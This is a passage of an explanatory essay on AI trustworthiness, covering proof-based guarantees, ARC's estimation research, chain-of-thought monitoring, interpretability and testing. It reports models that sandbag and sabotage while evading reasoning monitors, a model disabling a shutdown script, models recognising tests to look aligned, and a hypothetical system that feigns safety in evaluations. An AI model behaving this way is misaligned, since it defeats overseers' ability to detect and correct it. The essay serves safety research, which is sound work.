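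The method hasn't scaled to large networks, mainly because of these worst-case allowances. Suppose each of ten layers contains something unexplained that could change the result by up to 10%. If the ten errors are unrelated, many will cancel, and the total will typically be about 30%. But a proof has to allow for all ten pushing in the same direction, which could change the result by 160%. Even in their tiny networks, when Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately, the largest error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude bigger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Yip and colleagues' limits on the errors in their addition network were similarly loose.

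A proof also needs an exact definition of success. "The largest of four numbers" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "does no serious harm". And the guarantees in the table are averages that count every list equally, so a guarantee of 95.3% can't be used to identify which lists the network might get wrong, and in a dangerous system the cases it gets wrong matter most.

### Explanations for a computer to use

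The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid for that project and has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It has since stopped requiring strict proof or an explanation that a person can follow. According to *Competing with sampling*, a summary of its plans, the explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves.

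*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate the chance of AI failures too rare to show up in tests. Someone who rolls ten dice a million times will probably never see ten sixes, but anyone who knows how dice work can calculate that the chance is about one in 60 million. Similarly, an algorithm would estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate must never rely on the assumption that the model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour.

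ARC can already do this in some simple cases. For one basic kind of network with random weights, it can estimate the average output more efficiently than by running the network on many random inputs. It calculates statistics of the activations, such as their average and spread, one layer at a time.

Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this sort. ARC hopes to record the structure as it forms during training, since the workings of a finished network could in principle be as hard to recover as encrypted data. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, or on defining the behaviour it would want to reward.

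*Returning to ARC*, which ARC's executive director wrote in 2026 after coming back to run the organisation, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. The plan depends on every surprising result of a computation having a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also depends on that explanation not being much harder to find than the behaviour itself, which the director puts at less than 50%. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

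The case for trying ARC's approach anyway is that it might work when others don't. ARC's director guesses there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI is superhuman in most areas.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that if ARC looks for whatever explains a model's good performance, it may miss a tendency to scheme, because scheming isn't what makes the model perform well. Someone at ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, but admitted that the answers might not be more comforting.

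Under ARC's plan, the network would not have to resemble human thinking or be understood by people, but people would still have to trust the algorithm that makes the estimate. Trusting the algorithm is more reasonable than trusting the network, because people would design the algorithm and could test it on networks whose behaviour they already know. However, its estimates would be weaker than proofs, because they would rest on assumptions, such as that two quantities are unrelated, and could be badly wrong if those assumptions were false.

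### Reading a model's reasoning

Resemblance to human thinking is most useful in a model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading it gives developers a rare chance to see a model's intentions. The paper has more than 40 authors, including researchers from several rival companies.

Their argument begins with the design of a transformer, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer can return to a lower one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A model that has to do many steps, each depending on the last, must therefore write some of them down, like a person doing long multiplication on paper. Because the model learned to write from human text, it tends to use words in their ordinary senses. It often writes down steps on easier tasks too, although it doesn't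 need to.

When a model misbehaves, its written reasoning often shows it. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in this reasoning. Developers can use an automated monitor to read the reasoning and flag or block anything suspicious.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires much less resemblance to human thinking than Cannell claims for language models. It doesn't matter how strange the activations that produce the words are, provided that the words have their usual meanings and the model can't do the dangerous part of its thinking without them. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that these conditions always hold. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions may need hardly any reasoning.

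They also explain why even this much resemblance might not last. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning in readable English, and earlier research found that such training could make models drift away from it. Rewarding reasoning that looks good is also risky because it gives the model an incentive to disguise its thinking, which OpenAI tries to avoid. Training the final answers to look good could have a similar effect on the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both. A new design might also let a model reason at length in its activations without writing anything.

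*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using another language model to score how easy a model's written reasoning is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. The paper also suggests that an AI monitor might understand reasoning that people can't, which would make human language less important. But people would have no easy way to check the monitor's reports.

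By September 2026, the property had weakened in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage unnoticed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that the model's safety documentation calls the change a "substantial decrease", and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was one of Korbak's co-authors.

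OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests that told the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. OpenAI said it would continue to investigate the trend. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and said its findings showed the need for ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

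OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better alignment when the model has also become better at avoiding them.

Models' reasoning may become even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, a design that sends information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more steps of reasoning between one written word and the next. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Kokotajlo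 urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

### How much do people need to understand?

If the chain of thought becomes unreliable, developers will depend more on what they can learn from the activations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an influential case for studying them in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. He wanted something like an MRI scan that could reveal many problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, although he expected a really dependable scan to take five to ten years.

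Amodei's main evidence was the field's rapid progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and used another AI to label them. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case researchers had found about 3% of them at best. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several other teams identified it, some using interpretability tools. This was a good test because those teams didn't know what the fault was, though they did know that there was one.

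Such a scan depends on some resemblance to human thinking, because a label like "deception" is useful only if the model has something close to the human concept. The toxic persona feature would suit such a scan, but a dangerous tendency with no human counterpart might show up under a misleading label or none.

Later that year, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind was giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. He had himself led the study of the addition network, which came closer to that goal than almost any other study. The team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. It recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety and using the simplest method that works.

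Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were part of the reason. The team had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The researchers used a much simpler method, reading the chain of thought, to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour had looked like an attempt at self-preservation. When they made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised simple probes and said that safety needs a portfolio of methods.

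The pragmatic approach needs less understanding than Amodei's scan but about as much resemblance to human thinking. Any probe, such as one for deception, starts from a concept the researcher already has, and the model's chain of thought has to be in words she can follow.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher defended the original goal, comparing partial methods to changing a program's settings until it seems to work. Without knowing why the fix works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. A deeper understanding might still apply to future systems very different from today's, or at least give some warning before a safety method fails.

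The essay's best evidence is that explanations are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention units, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small language model did a simple task. The OpenAI team can now explain tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. The essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

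One reader replied that a large model contains too much detail for anyone ever to understand it fully. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain that a model won't lie about a medical result, for example, someone would have to rule out interference from the rest of the model. The reader thought that once researchers settle for less than certainty, the ambitious approach is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

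That is a strong objection to complete understanding, but partial understanding of an unfamiliar mechanism can still be useful. The ambitious approach is the only one of the three that could work without much resemblance, because its researchers try to follow whatever the network does, as they did with the addition network's circles. Another reader argued that a deeper understanding might also be harder to evade when developers train a model against it.

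### Trust from testing and experience

Doctors came to trust aspirin and general anaesthetics because the drugs worked well. This trust does not depend on resemblance or on understanding the mechanism. Scientists still disagree about how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but patients accept them because trials and long experience have shown what the drugs do at a given dose, and because an anaesthetist watches for trouble throughout an operation.

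AI developers could follow the same approach, but statistics limit what tests can show. If a system passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, we would need it to pass about three million tests in a row. If people used it 100 million times a day, it could still fail 100 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy emails, but not if they are successful attacks on a power grid.

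The tests also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system. In the late 1950s, pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide, which nobody had properly tested for safety in pregnancy, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. Similarly, KataGo's excellent record in normal games gave little indication of how it would play when an opponent built the right kind of ring. A track record also applies only to a particular product. Anaesthetists can use the same drug for decades, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

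Testing models has another problem that testing medicines doesn't, because a capable model may notice the test and behave better during it. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. After researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

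The 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use, since subtracting a direction can have other effects and removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested. But it is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, and that even a partial understanding of a model can make a failed test useful again. People also behave differently when they expect a test. Restaurant staff clean more thoroughly when they expect an inspector, which is why inspectors turn up unannounced, but it is harder to surprise a model that has read many descriptions of tests.

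*Returning to ARC* describes a worse possibility. A system with long-term aims of its own might seek as many users as possible, and so do anything to look safe in every evaluation. Training would then reward it for looking safe without changing its aims. Such a system would try to build up a long record of good behaviour.

Watching a system in real use avoids some of the problems with staged tests, because there are fewer signs that it is being tested. This works best for frequent faults that do limited damage, which people can notice and correct. But if a system misbehaved only when it was unlikely to be stopped, the first fault people observed might be a disaster.
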